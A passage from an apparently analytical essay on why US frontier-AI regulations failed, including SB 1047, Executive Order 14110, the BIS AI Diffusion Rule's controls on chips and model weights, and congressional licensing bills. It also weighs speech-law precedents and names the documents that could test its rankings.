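- Both cases were about source code that people write and read. A training program produces weights, and nobody can read a method or an argument in them directly. A researcher might answer that publishing weights is a way of reporting a scientific result.
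- A licensing system with clear standards, short deadlines and review by a judge would avoid much of what the court disliked in Bernstein's case.
- Courts have sometimes upheld limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 a third appeals court let stand an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech.

BIS avoided most of the constitutional problem by controlling only closed weights, because selling those privately to a foreign company is further from ordinary speech than publishing weights openly. No American law requiring a licence to publish weights ever took effect, so no one could test these precedents against one.

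### Which explanation fits which measure

The table ranks the explanations for each measure. It treats the AI Diffusion Rule's chip limits and its control on weights as two measures because they drew very different reactions.

| Measure | Best supported | Contributed | Little support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposition to its duties, and worry about California's AI industry | Doubts about using compute to trigger strict duties | Legal limits |
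| Executive Order 14110 and the BIS reporting draft | The change of president | A legal form that was easy to undo | DeepSeek; faults in the threshold |
| AI Diffusion Rule: chip limits | Objections from chip companies and allied governments | The change of president | Legal limits |
| AI Diffusion Rule: control on weights | Its inclusion in a rule that failed because of chips | A possible preference for restricting named models | Legal limits |
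| Licensing bills in Congress | Too little support among legislators | Late introduction, for the December 2024 bill | Court rulings on speech |

The ranking for the control on weights is the least certain, because the government never publicly explained why it removed the control. A researcher could sort the 67 comments that BIS (2025) recorded on the rule by whether they object to the chip limits, the control on weights or both. If many companies attacked the control on weights, it would seem less likely that the control was dropped because of the argument over chips. The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 could be even more useful. If it still contained a control on weights, someone in the government decided against the control between March and November, and the reasons for that decision would matter more than anything said in 2025.

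For SB 1047, the most useful documents would be the advice Newsom's staff gave him and the earlier drafts of his message. If they show that he offered to sign a bill with the same duties but a test based on capabilities, the technical explanation would rank first. If the small-models argument appears only in the last draft, written after he had decided, that explanation would rank even lower than it does now. Companies' lobbying reports are less useful, because California requires companies to list the bills they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each. State law also exempts the governor's correspondence from public-records requests.

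The Defense Production Act could matter more in explaining why the executive order failed if legal memos show that the new administration expected to lose in court. Members of the public can begin requesting the Biden White House's records in January 2030. The records should show whether its lawyers advised against a domestic licence or against controlling open weights, or whether officials never seriously considered either.
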